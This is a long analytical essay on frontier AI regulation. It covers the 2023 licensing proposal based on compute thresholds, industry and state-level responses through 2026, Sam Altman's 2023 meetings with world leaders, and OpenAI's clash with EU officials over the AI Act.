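Neither the testimony nor the post explained how the permits would work. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper with 24 authors, contained the most detailed design of that summer. Seven of them listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation, although the paper states that authorship does not imply endorsement by an author's employer. Two of the seven, Miles Brundage and Jade Leung of OpenAI, had also helped with the May post.

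The paper treats licensing as the strictest of several options, which also include voluntary certification and fines. It reserves licensing for the highest-risk activities, where weaker rules look inadequate, and describes it as potentially excessive for the models of 2023.

A developer has to know whether it needs a licence before training, when the model can't yet be tested. Regulators can use training compute as a proxy for danger because developers plan it in advance and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Anderljung and colleagues give 10²⁶ operations as an example threshold. They estimate that a training run of that size would have cost about $100 million or more in computing alone. Three months later, the White House used the same number in Executive Order 14110, but to require reporting rather than a licence.

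To get permission to develop a model, a company would need to show before training starts that it can protect the model from theft and has assessed the risks of the training run. A licence for release alone would come too late if someone stole the model first, or if the company did harm with it internally.

During and after training, the developer assesses what dangerous things the model can do and how reliably it behaves as intended. Outside experts repeat the assessment with enough access and time to do it thoroughly. A capability counts as dangerous only if the model makes harm significantly more likely. For example, a model that repeats instructions for making a weapon adds little danger if anyone can already look them up.

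**Standards and permission to release.** Agreed standards then translate the findings into conditions. Anderljung and colleagues sketch four levels.

| Finding | Example | What the developer may do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers school questions about biology | Release it without extra restrictions |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads and combines scientific papers as well as a person, without new insights | Release it, watch it closely for perhaps 12 months, and keep the weights from high-risk parties |
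| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Release it with safeguards, such as identity checks on customers and limits on further training |
| Severe risk that safeguards cannot contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it locked up, and consider deleting it |

Users find abilities that testers missed, so the developer repeats a lighter assessment every few months. If the risk has grown, the regulator can tighten the licence's conditions or revoke it. This works only if the developer can still withdraw the model, so the paper advises against publishing the weights until doing so looks safe.

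Under the proposal, a company planning a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of about $300 million, would first obtain a development licence. If tests showed that the model could help with vaccines and, without safeguards, with vaccine-evading pathogens, the regulator could permit release to identified customers only. If outside researchers found an inexpensive way around the safeguards six months later, the regulator could withdraw the licence. Because customers would reach the model only through the company's servers, the company could switch it off the same day.

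A second company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, for about $20 million, and publishes the weights. The company needs no licence, though ordinary laws on fraud and privacy still apply. GPT-4, which had alarmed the senators, was probably trained with about the same number of operations, so it would not have needed a licence either.

But somebody else could download the second company's weights and continue training until the total passed 10²⁶, and nobody could then recall the copies. Anderljung and colleagues noticed this gap and suggested some minimal rules on publishing weights for models as small as a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. Under those rules, the second company would lose part of its exemption.

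### Where the idea came from

Lawyers had proposed government approval of algorithms years before ChatGPT. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), Andrew Tutt called for a federal agency that could keep some algorithms off the market until it had approved them, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines. Matthew Scherer had suggested in 2016 that an agency certify AI systems and that courts treat the makers of certified ones more leniently. In a January 2022 poll cited by Anderljung and colleagues, 52% of Americans polled supported pre-approval of certain AI systems on the FDA model.

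The narrower idea of licensing only large models was also circulating by the spring of 2023. Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told senators in April that the country needed "a licensing regime" that took account of the compute used for a model. The British white paper of March had raised the possibility of a duty to report models over a certain size. Gary Marcus, who sat beside Altman at the hearing, had just called for an international AI agency in *The Economist*. Altman himself had argued in a 2015 blog post, before OpenAI existed, that governments should regulate the development of superhuman AI.

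On this record, Altman amplified an existing idea. His support still mattered because a chief executive who asks for a licence on his own product gives a senator better political cover than a law review article does. The law firm Pillsbury listed Durbin, Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker as supporters of a federal AI agency at the hearing. Welch had proposed a digital regulator the year before, so he needed no persuading.

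OpenAI's proposal was distinctive in its threshold, because Altman wanted the strict rules to apply only to systems more powerful than any then on the market. An agency modeled on the FDA would instead examine products before the public used them, and Marcus wanted a review before any system reached 100 million people, as ChatGPT already had.

### A divided industry

Microsoft came closest to OpenAI's position. On 25 May 2023 its president, Brad Smith, published a blueprint that supported licences for highly capable models and also proposed licensing the data centres that run them. Microsoft was one of the few companies that could readily qualify for both licences.

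Google disagreed about the agency. In comments to the Commerce Department in June, it recommended a "hub-and-spoke" system instead of a department of AI, with NIST advising the regulators that already oversee banking, health and other fields. Yet two Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote the licensing paper a month later, so the paper's author list is weak evidence of their employers' positions.

IBM sent its chief privacy officer, Christina Montgomery, to the May hearing, where she wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring or elections, rather than the technology itself. Graham asked whether a company should need a licence to produce such tools. Montgomery answered "some of them, potentially, yes", but opposed a new agency. Later in the hearing Booker got her to agree that she could imagine the need for a specialised one. By September IBM was arguing publicly against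 a licensing regime and for open development.

Meta, which had released the weights of Llama 2 in July, was the most hostile to the proposal. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, told the Financial Times in October that regulating research and development would be counterproductive, and accused the leading companies of seeking regulatory capture in the name of safety.

Anthropic asked for something close to a licence but didn't call it that. When Amodei testified to Blumenthal's subcommittee on 25 July, he said that new models should have to pass safety tests, some run by government security experts, before the public could use them. He also wanted more money for NIST, because the science of such tests was immature.

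Business models explain much of this split. OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to models on servers they controlled, so they could shut a model down if a regulator ordered it. Meta gave its models away, and IBM sold services that relied partly on open models. Google doesn't fit this pattern. It had closed models and plenty of money for compliance, yet it argued against the new agency. If licensing was a scheme by the largest companies to keep out competitors, Google did not take part in it.

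### Incumbents, open models and dangerous industries

The most common objection is that a licence protects the companies that already have one. Hawley told the witnesses that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and proposed letting injured people sue instead. Marcus supported an agency but warned of rules so burdensome "that only the big players can do it". Jeremy Howard, a researcher who had given feedback on the white paper, responded to the paper in July with the essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that a general-purpose model is like a computer in that nobody can make it safe for every use in advance, and that requiring such safety would leave the most powerful models to a few companies and the state.

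Anderljung and colleagues concede much of this. They list concentrated power and regulatory capture among the risks of their own scheme, and recommend subsidies for small developers, action against abuses of market dominance, and a waiting period before officials can take jobs in the industry. Altman was less worried, telling Booker that having only a few companies at the frontier had benefits as well as dangers, since the government would have fewer to watch. Fewer companies would be easier to inspect, but Altman led one of them and so had an interest in this view.

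Developers of open models cannot comply with an order to withdraw a model once they have published its weights, and subsidies cannot solve this problem. A strict licence would therefore come close to banning the publication of weights for any model above the threshold that might later prove dangerous.

Defenders of licensing reply that a company able to spend $100 million on a single training run can afford to comply. They add that governments routinely license dangerous industries, including airlines, power stations, drug makers and banks. Some of these rules also cover research. In the United States, the builder of an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate to test it, and laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens must register with the government, assess the security risk that staff pose, and accept inspections.

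These precedents show that licensing is normal, not that it is harmless to competition. The Civil Aeronautics Board, the standard example of capture, also worked by granting permission, but based its decisions on whether the market needed another airline. A safety certificate instead depends on whether an aircraft is fit to fly, a test that a new manufacturer can pass as well as an old one.

An AI licence would resemble the safety certificate only if regulators had a reliable test of fitness. Regulators had no such test in 2023, as Anderljung and colleagues said. Without one, officials would have to rely on paperwork and reputation, which favour large companies.

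The promise to spare small developers also depends on dangerous models remaining expensive to train. As algorithms improve, developers can build more capable models with the same amount of compute, so a fixed threshold would exempt increasingly capable models. Lowering the threshold to keep up would subject smaller and smaller companies to the rules. Altman acknowledged at the hearing that better algorithms might make it necessary to lower the threshold.

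The case for licensing also depends on the kind of harm. Lawsuits can compensate someone harmed by a chatbot's bad medical advice, but they are a poor answer to an engineered pandemic. People who doubt that AI will ever contribute to such a disaster have little reason to accept the burdens of licensing, while those who expect it soon may tolerate a more concentrated market to prevent it. Evidence of severe capabilities has grown since 2023. Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) reported that OpenAI classed its Astra model as the first to reach the company's own "critical" level of cyber capability.

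### From licences to disclosure

Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law on 8 September 2023. Under it, an independent body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. The senators adopted Altman's proposal for licensing but not his exemption for existing products, and they added the right to sue that Hawley had proposed. Smith supported the framework when he testified four days later. Congress never enacted it.

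The next serious attempt to bind frontier developers was California's Senate Bill 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, almost exactly the figures in the 2023 white paper. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. They would not have needed a permit or any other official approval before releasing a model, but the state attorney general could have sued developers that broke the rules.

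OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, arguing that such rules should come from Congress and not from individual states. Google and Meta opposed it too. Anthropic secured amendments and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The bill's threshold was meant to address the complaint about small companies, but Newsom objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

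Altman had asked for a federal agency in 2023, so OpenAI could say it had been consistent. But SB 1047 required less of OpenAI than a licence would have, and no federal licence was expected.

Altman's position changed more plainly on 8 May 2025, when he returned to the Senate for a hearing about competition with China. Ted Cruz of Texas asked how harmful it would be for the United States to follow the EU and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process", according to a transcript by the note-taking service Coconote. Altman replied that it would be "disastrous". Asked about NIST setting standards, he said, "I don't think we need it", but allowed that it could help. He did favour "sensible regulation that does not slow us down" (Lima-Strong 2025, *Transcript*).

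Cruz's question was loaded, and a licence need not follow the European model. But it is still a form of prior approval, and Altman had asked for it two years earlier in nearly the same setting. The blogger thezvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guessed that Altman was representing his business and adapting to a changed mood in Washington. Goldman (2025), in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S*, described the lawmakers as largely friendly and deferential. Altman had already told Welch in 2023 that an agency might slow American industry and let China get ahead, but what was then a caveat had become his main argument.

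In May 2023, a licence requirement starting at 10²⁶ training operations would have applied to no model on the market. By May 2025, outside estimates put xAI's Grok 3 above that threshold, and probably OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as well, so the requirement would probably have delayed OpenAI's own releases.

Three states have since passed laws on frontier developers, and none of the laws requires a licence. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the duties in California and New York, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes those in Illinois.

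| Law | In force from | Main duties | Permission before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Not required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, and an independent audit every year from 2028 | Not required |

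New York's registration requirement most resembles a licence, but developers register by telling the state who they are and do not need its permission to build or release a model. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

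One state has passed a law requiring outside audits, one of Altman's three requests in 2023. The safety standards have been adopted in a weaker form, since companies write the frameworks themselves. No state has created a licensing agency.

### Proposals in 2026

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for assessing frontier models and expressly excluded mandatory licensing before deployment, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Officials may get up to 30 days with a model before its release. Axios reported that Altman called the review of Astra "a productive process". He has thus welcomed voluntary government testing before release, though he earlier called compulsory approval disastrous.

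That month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it would need export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers had found ways around their safeguards. Mills describes this as the first direct use of American export controls on model weights. An export licence controls transfers abroad but does not determine whether a company may train a model or offer it at home.

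Congress had dozens of AI bills before it by September, according to Bullis's *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (2026). Several would give the government more information or more emergency power without requiring developers to get a licence. A House bill of 25 June would make developers report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Another, from Ted Lieu of California, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

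Hawley and Blumenthal have stayed closer to their original idea. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which they introduced in September 2025, would bar developers from releasing advanced models unless they took part in a Department of Energy testing programme, though they would not have to pass the tests.

The nearest thing to a licence in 2026 is a bill that three senators were drafting in September. They were John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Cruz, who had invited Altman to condemn prior approval the year before. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe, and would let the government block a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal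 court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

A licence would require a company to wait for officials' approval, whereas the senators' plan would let it go ahead unless officials blocked it. This difference would matter most when tests were slow or inconclusive. The negotiators were still arguing about who should run the tests, and by mid-September they had published no text.

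## Sam Altman's tour of 22 countries

Altman announced a world tour in the spring of 2023. One stop was Washington, where he asked senators for a licensing agency on 16 May. OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023), published on 29 June, gives the total as 25 cities in 22 countries on six continents, over four weeks in May and June.

Many press reports give 16 or 17 cities because they relied on the plan. 80 Level's *OpenAI CEO To Go on Global Tour to Engage with Users* (2023) announced 16 cities on five continents. ETCentric's *OpenAI's Altman Talks Up Machine Learning on Global Tour* (2023) listed 17, including Melbourne, which would account for the sixth continent. Altman then added to those 17 Warsaw, Berlin, Amman, Doha, Abu Dhabi and Lisbon, where he attended the Bilderberg meeting, a private annual gathering of politicians and executives. These six stops bring the count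 to 23, close to OpenAI's figure.

Altman met Prime Minister Fumio Kishida in Tokyo on 10 April, before the four weeks that OpenAI counted as the tour, though ETCentric included the meeting. It set a pattern for what followed. Komiya and Sugiyama (2023) reported in *Japan govt eyes AI adoption as OpenAI CEO visits PM Kishida* that Altman talked about a Japanese office after the meeting, while the government's spokesman talked about both the merits and risks of AI.

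### The leaders who received him

Most of the leaders Altman met on the tour ran governments. Pedro Sánchez of Spain brought his economy minister to their meeting, according to La Moncloa's *The President of the Government of Spain advocates guaranteeing Artificial Intelligence* (2023). At an IE University event during the same visit to Madrid, Altman called for regulation to reduce the risks of AI. He saw Emmanuel Macron at the Élysée the next day, as Reuters' *France's Macron to host meeting with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman in Paris* (2023) had announced, and Mateusz Morawiecki of Poland the same week, according to Polskie Radio's *OpenAI eyes Poland for new office location, praises local IT talent* (2023). After dinner with Rishi Sunak in London, he met Chancellor Olaf Scholz in Germany, according to The Vibes' *OpenAI boss urges EU to be 'proactive' with AI regulation* (2023).

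Narendra Modi of India and Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea each met Altman for about an hour. The Quint's *From Modi's Office to IIIT Delhi* quotes Altman on the length of the Modi meeting, and Daum's *Altman pinpoints chips as Korea's focus in talks with Yoon* (2023) gives the length of the Yoon meeting.

In Israel, by contrast, Altman spoke to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu only by telephone. Isaac Herzog received him on 5 June, but Herzog is a largely ceremonial head of state and could not commit the government to anything. Reports said that Altman had declined to meet Netanyahu, but both men denied it and said that Netanyahu had never formally asked, according to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu speaks to visiting OpenAI CEO Sam Altman, discusses cooperation*.

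The table also includes Ursula von der Leyen, who heads the European Commission but not a national government, and a deputy prime minister of the United Arab Emirates. *EU chief meets Open AI CEO, says 'We must mitigate AI risks'* (Goyal, 2023) covers von der Leyen's meeting, and *Maktoum bin Mohammed meets with CEO of company behind ChatGPT* (Dubai Protocol, 2023) covers the deputy prime minister's. The Israeli and Indian governments published their own accounts in *President Herzog meets OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (Embassy of Israel) and a post by the Indian prime minister's office (PMIndia, 2023).

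| Date (2023) | Leader | Office | What each side said | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Fumio Kishida | Prime minister of Japan | Kishida's spokesman: they discussed AI's merits and its risks to privacy and copyright. Altman: OpenAI was considering an office in Japan | Komiya and Sugiyama |
| 22 May | Pedro Sánchez | Prime minister of Spain | Sánchez: the world needs a supervisory body for AI, and the EU's AI Act matters | La Moncloa |
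| 23 May | Emmanuel Macron | President of France, with executive power | Macron's office, beforehand: the agenda was France's place in the AI race and European regulation | Reuters |
| 22–26 May | Mateusz Morawiecki | Prime minister of Poland | Morawiecki's office: they discussed openings for Polish companies and legal rules. Altman: Poland "would be an interesting place" for an office | Polskie Radio |
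| About 25 May | Olaf Scholz | Chancellor of Germany | Altman: they discussed how to regulate AI without restricting innovation too much | The Vibes |
| By 2 June | Ursula von der Leyen | President of the European Commission | Von der Leyen: "we must mitigate risks and build trust" | Goyal |
| 5 June | Isaac Herzog | President of Israel, a ceremonial office | Herzog: AI needs an international convention and organisation. Altman: leaders everywhere want to reduce the risks | Embassy of Israel |
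| 6 June | Sheikh Maktoum bin Mohammed | Deputy prime minister of the UAE | Sheikh Maktoum's side: they discussed partnerships between OpenAI and the government | Dubai Protocol |
| 8 June | Narendra Modi | Prime minister of India | Modi: India welcomes collaborations that speed up its "digital transformation". Altman: they discussed India's opportunities and global regulation | PMIndia, The Quint |
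| 9 June | Yoon Suk Yeol | President of South Korea, with executive power | Yoon: the world needs AI standards quickly. Altman: Korea should concentrate on semiconductors | Daum |

### What each side wanted

Altman told an audience in Seoul that he was on a "diplomatic mission". Business Insider's *Sam Altman is AI's compelling preacher* (2023) summarized his pitch as two claims, that AI would work for a country only if the country worked with it, and that it was coming anyway. Signing deals mattered less on such a trip than gaining the goodwill of governments and speaking to large groups of developers. In Middle East AI News' *Sam Altman's Middle East tour*, an observer was puzzled that he passed through Israel, Jordan, Qatar and the UAE in barely three days without announcing a deal, since technology companies usually arrange a few for their chief executive to sign.

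Altman did have practical needs. OpenAI was looking for a place to put a European office, which he told Bloomberg would be "a research and engineering office in Europe, not a regulatory one", according to Polskie Radio. The company also needed memory chips, and it needed text in languages other than English to improve its models' performance in them. Varshal Gupta, the founder of an Indian AI start-up, suggested to Business Insider that Altman might be after Indian government data that wasn't available online. Gupta was guessing as an outsider, but his guess is plausible.

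Governments wanted some of the growth. Poland wanted work for its companies, and Dubai wanted partners for its plan to put more government services online. Several also wanted international standing. Israeli President Isaac Herzog offered to lead a worldwide discussion on the ethics of AI. In Abu Dhabi, one of the speakers before Altman said the Emirates would be "central to AI regulation globally", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI* (2023). The article reported that the speaker came from a unit of G42, an AI company with ties to the UAE's national security adviser, and that rights groups accuse the UAE of using spyware against activists and journalists.

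Photographs of Altman with prime ministers were useful both to leaders who wanted to look modern and to OpenAI, which regulators had begun to investigate. Italy's privacy regulator had blocked ChatGPT at the end of March, shortly before Altman flew to Tokyo. Quartz interpreted the tour as an attempt to shape regulation, but also saw a real need for somebody to explain the technology to national leaders.

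### Japan, South Korea and India

Shortly before Altman met Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, the chief cabinet secretary, Hirokazu Matsuno, said that the government would consider using tools such as ChatGPT if it could resolve concerns about privacy and cybersecurity, according to Aaj News' *Japan eyes AI adoption as OpenAI CEO visits PM Kishida* (2023). Altman promised models that were better at Japanese language and culture.

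Despite Altman's welcome in Japan, the country's privacy regulator warned OpenAI at the start of June 2023 not to collect sensitive personal data without people's consent. In April 2024, OpenAI opened its first Asian office in Tokyo and offered a version of GPT-4 tuned for Japanese. Altman had told reporters he hoped to do both.

The most likely case of influence on policy is the Hiroshima AI Process. The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, set it up in May 2023, only weeks after Altman had met Kishida, the summit's host. That October it produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, which was close to what Altman was asking for. But AI would almost certainly have been on the agenda without his visit, because Japan was chairing the G7 in the year after ChatGPT's release. Six other governments and the EU also had to agree.

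**South Korea.** Yoon asked Altman which field his country should concentrate on, and Altman said semiconductors. He said that OpenAI relied heavily on chips from Taiwan and that demand for Korean memory chips would grow. He also called on South Korea to reduce regulation of AI products and services and to take an active part in setting international standards, according to The Korea Times' *President Yoon, OpenAI CEO discuss ways to enhance AI cooperation* (2023). Daum's report, which draws on a written statement from Yoon's office, includes the call on standards but not the call to reduce regulation.

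South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. A parliamentary subcommittee had approved an early version in February 2023, four months before Altman arrived, so his visit did not prompt the law. The act is much less strict than the EU's, and its fines are small. OpenAI presumably prefers this, but Korean legislators had their own commercial reasons for keeping the rules light.

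The chip business did grow, and in October 2025 Samsung and SK hynix signed letters of intent to supply memory for OpenAI's data centres. They are the world's two largest makers of memory chips, so OpenAI would have had to talk to them whoever was president.

**India.** In the spring of 2023 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told parliament that the government was not considering a law to regulate AI (*Government not considering to regulate AI growth, says Ashwini Vaishnaw*). By June his deputy, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, was saying "We will regulate AI". These two statements and the date of Altman's meeting with Modi are not enough to show that Altman caused the change.

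Chandrasekhar had set out his position on AI regulation before Altman's visit. Asked about Altman's ideas in May, he called Altman "obviously a smart man" but said that India had smart people too, with their own views on AI guardrails. If a "United Nations of AI" ever came about, he said, "more power to it", but India would still protect its own citizens. *Sam Altman meets PM Modi* (Das, 2023) reports that on 9 June, the day after Altman met Modi, Chandrasekhar repeated this position and said that India would regulate AI "through the prism of user harm", a principle he dated to 2014.

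This programme differed from Altman's because it focused on harm to users, which comes from products already on sale. Modi's public reply to Altman did not mention regulation.

In March 2024 India's technology ministry told platforms to get its permission before offering untested AI models to Indian users, but it dropped the requirement two weeks later after start-ups protested. That same month the cabinet approved about $1.25 billion for a national AI programme, including public computing power and Indian models. Altman had said in Delhi that "some nationally funded AI effort feels like a good idea" (Phartiyal, 2023, *OpenAI's Sam Altman says governments should back A.I. research*). However, governments seldom need outside encouragement to fund a fashionable industry, and a programme to build Indian models gives OpenAI competitors as well as customers.

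Of these leaders, Netanyahu was the quickest to follow with a decision. He pledged a national AI strategy after speaking to Altman and Elon Musk, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel's Netanyahu calls Elon Musk, Sam Altman, pledges national AI strategy* (2023). The calls may well have prompted the announcement, but Israel's innovation ministry had already put a draft AI policy out for comment in late 2022.

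### The message in London, Munich and Abu Dhabi

Altman's public position hardly varied between stops. As in his Senate testimony, he wanted strict rules for future systems and light regulation of current products.

At University College London on 24 May, Altman asked regulators to find a middle way between America's hands-off tradition and Europe's readiness to legislate. He said that stopping open-source development would be "a real shame". But he also said that if somebody built a superintelligence, some global rules would probably be appropriate, and the world should treat the largest systems at least as seriously as nuclear material. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk* (Kahn, 2023) also reported that Altman had come to expect billions of copies of useful tools in many people's hands instead of a single, extremely capable and inherently dangerous machine.

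In Munich the next day, he said governments should start on an international framework "as soon as we can" and opposed a pause in development, according to the technical university that hosted him (TUM, 2023). When the audience asked him to publish OpenAI's code, he declined because a company cannot take back a model it has released. He had praised open source in London, but evidently meant models smaller than OpenAI's.

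Altman used his starkest language in Abu Dhabi on 6 June, when he said "We face existential risk" and again cited the nuclear agency as a model. He qualified this by saying that AI was "not that dangerous today but it can get dangerous fast". Three days later he applied the same view to South Korea, asking Yoon to cut rules on products and help write international standards.

Like the licence Altman had proposed to senators, the strict half of this programme placed no burden on OpenAI in 2023. His consistency counts somewhat in his favour, since he would have told Brussels and Abu Dhabi different things if he were merely flattering his hosts. But he could also have been consistent because the position suited OpenAI.

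Outside the hall in London, about half a dozen protesters held signs calling on OpenAI to stop trying to build artificial general intelligence. One of them used a megaphone to accuse Altman of having a Messiah complex. Alistair Stewart, a graduate student who had helped to organise the protest, told Kahn that they wanted a halt to systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had "solved alignment", meaning found a way to stop a superintelligent AI from acting against humanity. Stewart also talked about more immediate concerns, such as jobs, bias and misinformation.

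Inside, nearly a thousand people had come to hear Altman, and admirers crowded around him afterwards for selfies and business advice. An OpenAI press officer said it had been like that "pretty much everywhere" on the trip. Altman was having dinner with the prime minister that evening. The protesters had a slower route to politicians, whom Stewart said they hoped to reach through public opinion.

### What OpenAI said leaders wanted

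In a post on 29 June, OpenAI described what it had heard from policymakers as "remarkably consistent". It said they wanted the benefits of AI with suitable guardrails, continuing dialogue with the leading labs, and safety commitments from those labs, and that they were open to exploring a global framework for powerful future systems. This is the company's own summary of private conversations, and it matches what the company was proposing.

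The global framework has decent independent support. According to the Spanish government's statement, Sánchez defended the need for a global supervisory body. Herzog and Yoon also spoke in favour of international action. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Says 'Optimistic' on Global AI Coordination* (2023) reported that Altman told students in Tokyo on 12 June that he had started the trip "sceptical" about quick global cooperation on existential risk and was finishing it "quite optimistic".

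It is less clear that the leaders arrived at the idea independently. Sánchez spoke on 22 May, the day OpenAI published its proposal for an international agency. Herzog told Altman "I truly agree with you" that AI was like nuclear weapons, and congratulated him on signing the extinction statement the week before. This is direct evidence that a head of state adopted the lab's framing, although Herzog does not make policy. Yoon, by contrast, wanted standards to prevent side effects of ChatGPT, a product that anyone could already use. Chandrasekhar's indifference to a United Nations of AI is also hard to reconcile with a consensus.

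There is much less support for the claim about safety commitments. None of the Spanish, Israeli, Indian or Korean accounts mentions promises by labs, though these accounts are short and polite, and officials may have raised the subject without saying so publicly. The White House certainly wanted commitments, and announced them 22 days after OpenAI's post. In the post, OpenAI also promised more work on safety tests before release, adversarial testing and ways to trace AI-generated content, and all three appear in the White House text. OpenAI may have described a wish for commitments as worldwide when it was discussing them mainly with Washington.

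The summary also omits that Yoon wanted to talk about chips, that Morawiecki wanted business for Polish companies, and that Altman had asked a president for less regulation.

### Later dealings with governments

Altman set out on another tour in February 2025, with stops planned in Tokyo, New Delhi, Dubai and Germany (Rai, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *OpenAI's Sam Altman heads for another world tour as AI race tightens*). In May 2025 OpenAI started a programme called OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments help with data centres and AI services. Its first target was ten projects, with no stated deadline (OpenAI, 2025). By January 2026 the programme was run by George Osborne, a former British finance minister. In *How countries can end the capability overhang* (Osborne, 2026), he argued that countries slow to use AI risk falling behind in ways that are hard to reverse, which is more or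 less what Altman had told his hosts in 2023.

The first partner was the UAE. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* describes a cluster of data centres in Abu Dhabi that will draw a gigawatt of power, with G42 among the partners. *UAE President receives OpenAI CEO* (2025), on the UAE President's website, reports that the president met Altman in September 2025. Altman's 2023 visit to Abu Dhabi may have helped with introductions, but OpenAI thanked Trump for making the deal possible, and American export policy on chips probably mattered more than the visit.

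Three years later, Altman was still asking for a global framework. He attended his first G7 summit in June 2026, at Macron's personal invitation, Quartz (2026) reported. Over lunch he told the leaders that the world needed an "international forum" to set standards for testing AI, according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). On 1 July he proposed in the Financial Times that the United States lead the forum. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) pointed out that a model in training is much harder to inspect than an aircraft or an enrichment plant.

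## OpenAI and the European Union's AI Act

During the European leg of his tour, Altman said OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. The Council and the European Parliament had not yet agreed on the law, and one of the main unresolved issues was how to treat general-purpose models.

### High-risk uses and models with no single use

The draft kept its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, mostly those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, education and credit. Before selling such a system, a company would have to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep records, make human oversight possible and show that the system met these requirements. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) traces the approach to a Commission white paper of February 2020, in which risk depended on sector and intended use. Its drafters were thinking of the automated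 systems that were spreading at the time. But OpenAI released GPT-3 a few months later, and one customer could use it to sort job applicants while another used it to write advertisements.

Legislators could put the Act's duties on the company that built the model, on the company that turned it into a high-risk product, or on both. Microsoft and Google wanted the duties to fall on whoever chose the high-risk use. The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) cites a warning from ALLAI, an organisation for responsible AI, that small businesses would then carry the whole burden and might be unable to comply. The US government sided with the companies. In an October 2022 paper quoted in Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), American officials wrote that a model's supplier may know little about how customers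 later use it.

Both complaints were fair, because a small firm cannot see how the developer trained the model and the developer cannot see everything its customers do with it. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, recommended in *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) that developers and their customers share responsibility, and Parliament moved towards that approach in the spring of 2023.

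### The threat to leave and its withdrawal

On Wednesday 24 May, on the sidelines of his talk at University College London, Altman said, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating," adding that there were "technical limits to what's possible". *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023), published by TIME, was the first report of the remark. Altman called the law "not inherently flawed" but had "a lot" of criticisms, chiefly of how it defined high-risk systems. He also said he had discussed the Act with EU regulators during the tour.

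Altman told Reuters the same day that the draft was over-regulation, but added that "we have heard it's going to get pulled back", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023). He suggested changing the definition of a general-purpose AI system.

His complaint about the high-risk label was partly out of date. Two parliamentary committees had voted on 11 May to give foundation models their own duties, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*. The complaint better fitted the Council's position of December 2022, which applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems. Negotiators still had to choose between the two texts.

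On Thursday Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, wrote on Twitter that there was "no point in attempting blackmail", AFP reported. He told Reuters that the rules protected citizens and "cannot be bargained". But Breton wanted OpenAI's cooperation, because he was promoting a voluntary pact with AI companies to cover the years before the law took effect. Brad Smith of Microsoft said he was optimistic that "reason will prevail".

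Dragoș Tudorache, who helped lead Parliament's work on the Act, thought the quarrel was about transparency. His colleagues had added a requirement to disclose copyrighted material used in training, and OpenAI had kept GPT-4's training data secret, partly for competitive reasons. "I don't see a reason why any company would shy away from transparency," he said, according to Mukherjee and Coulter in *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI says has no plans to leave Europe*.

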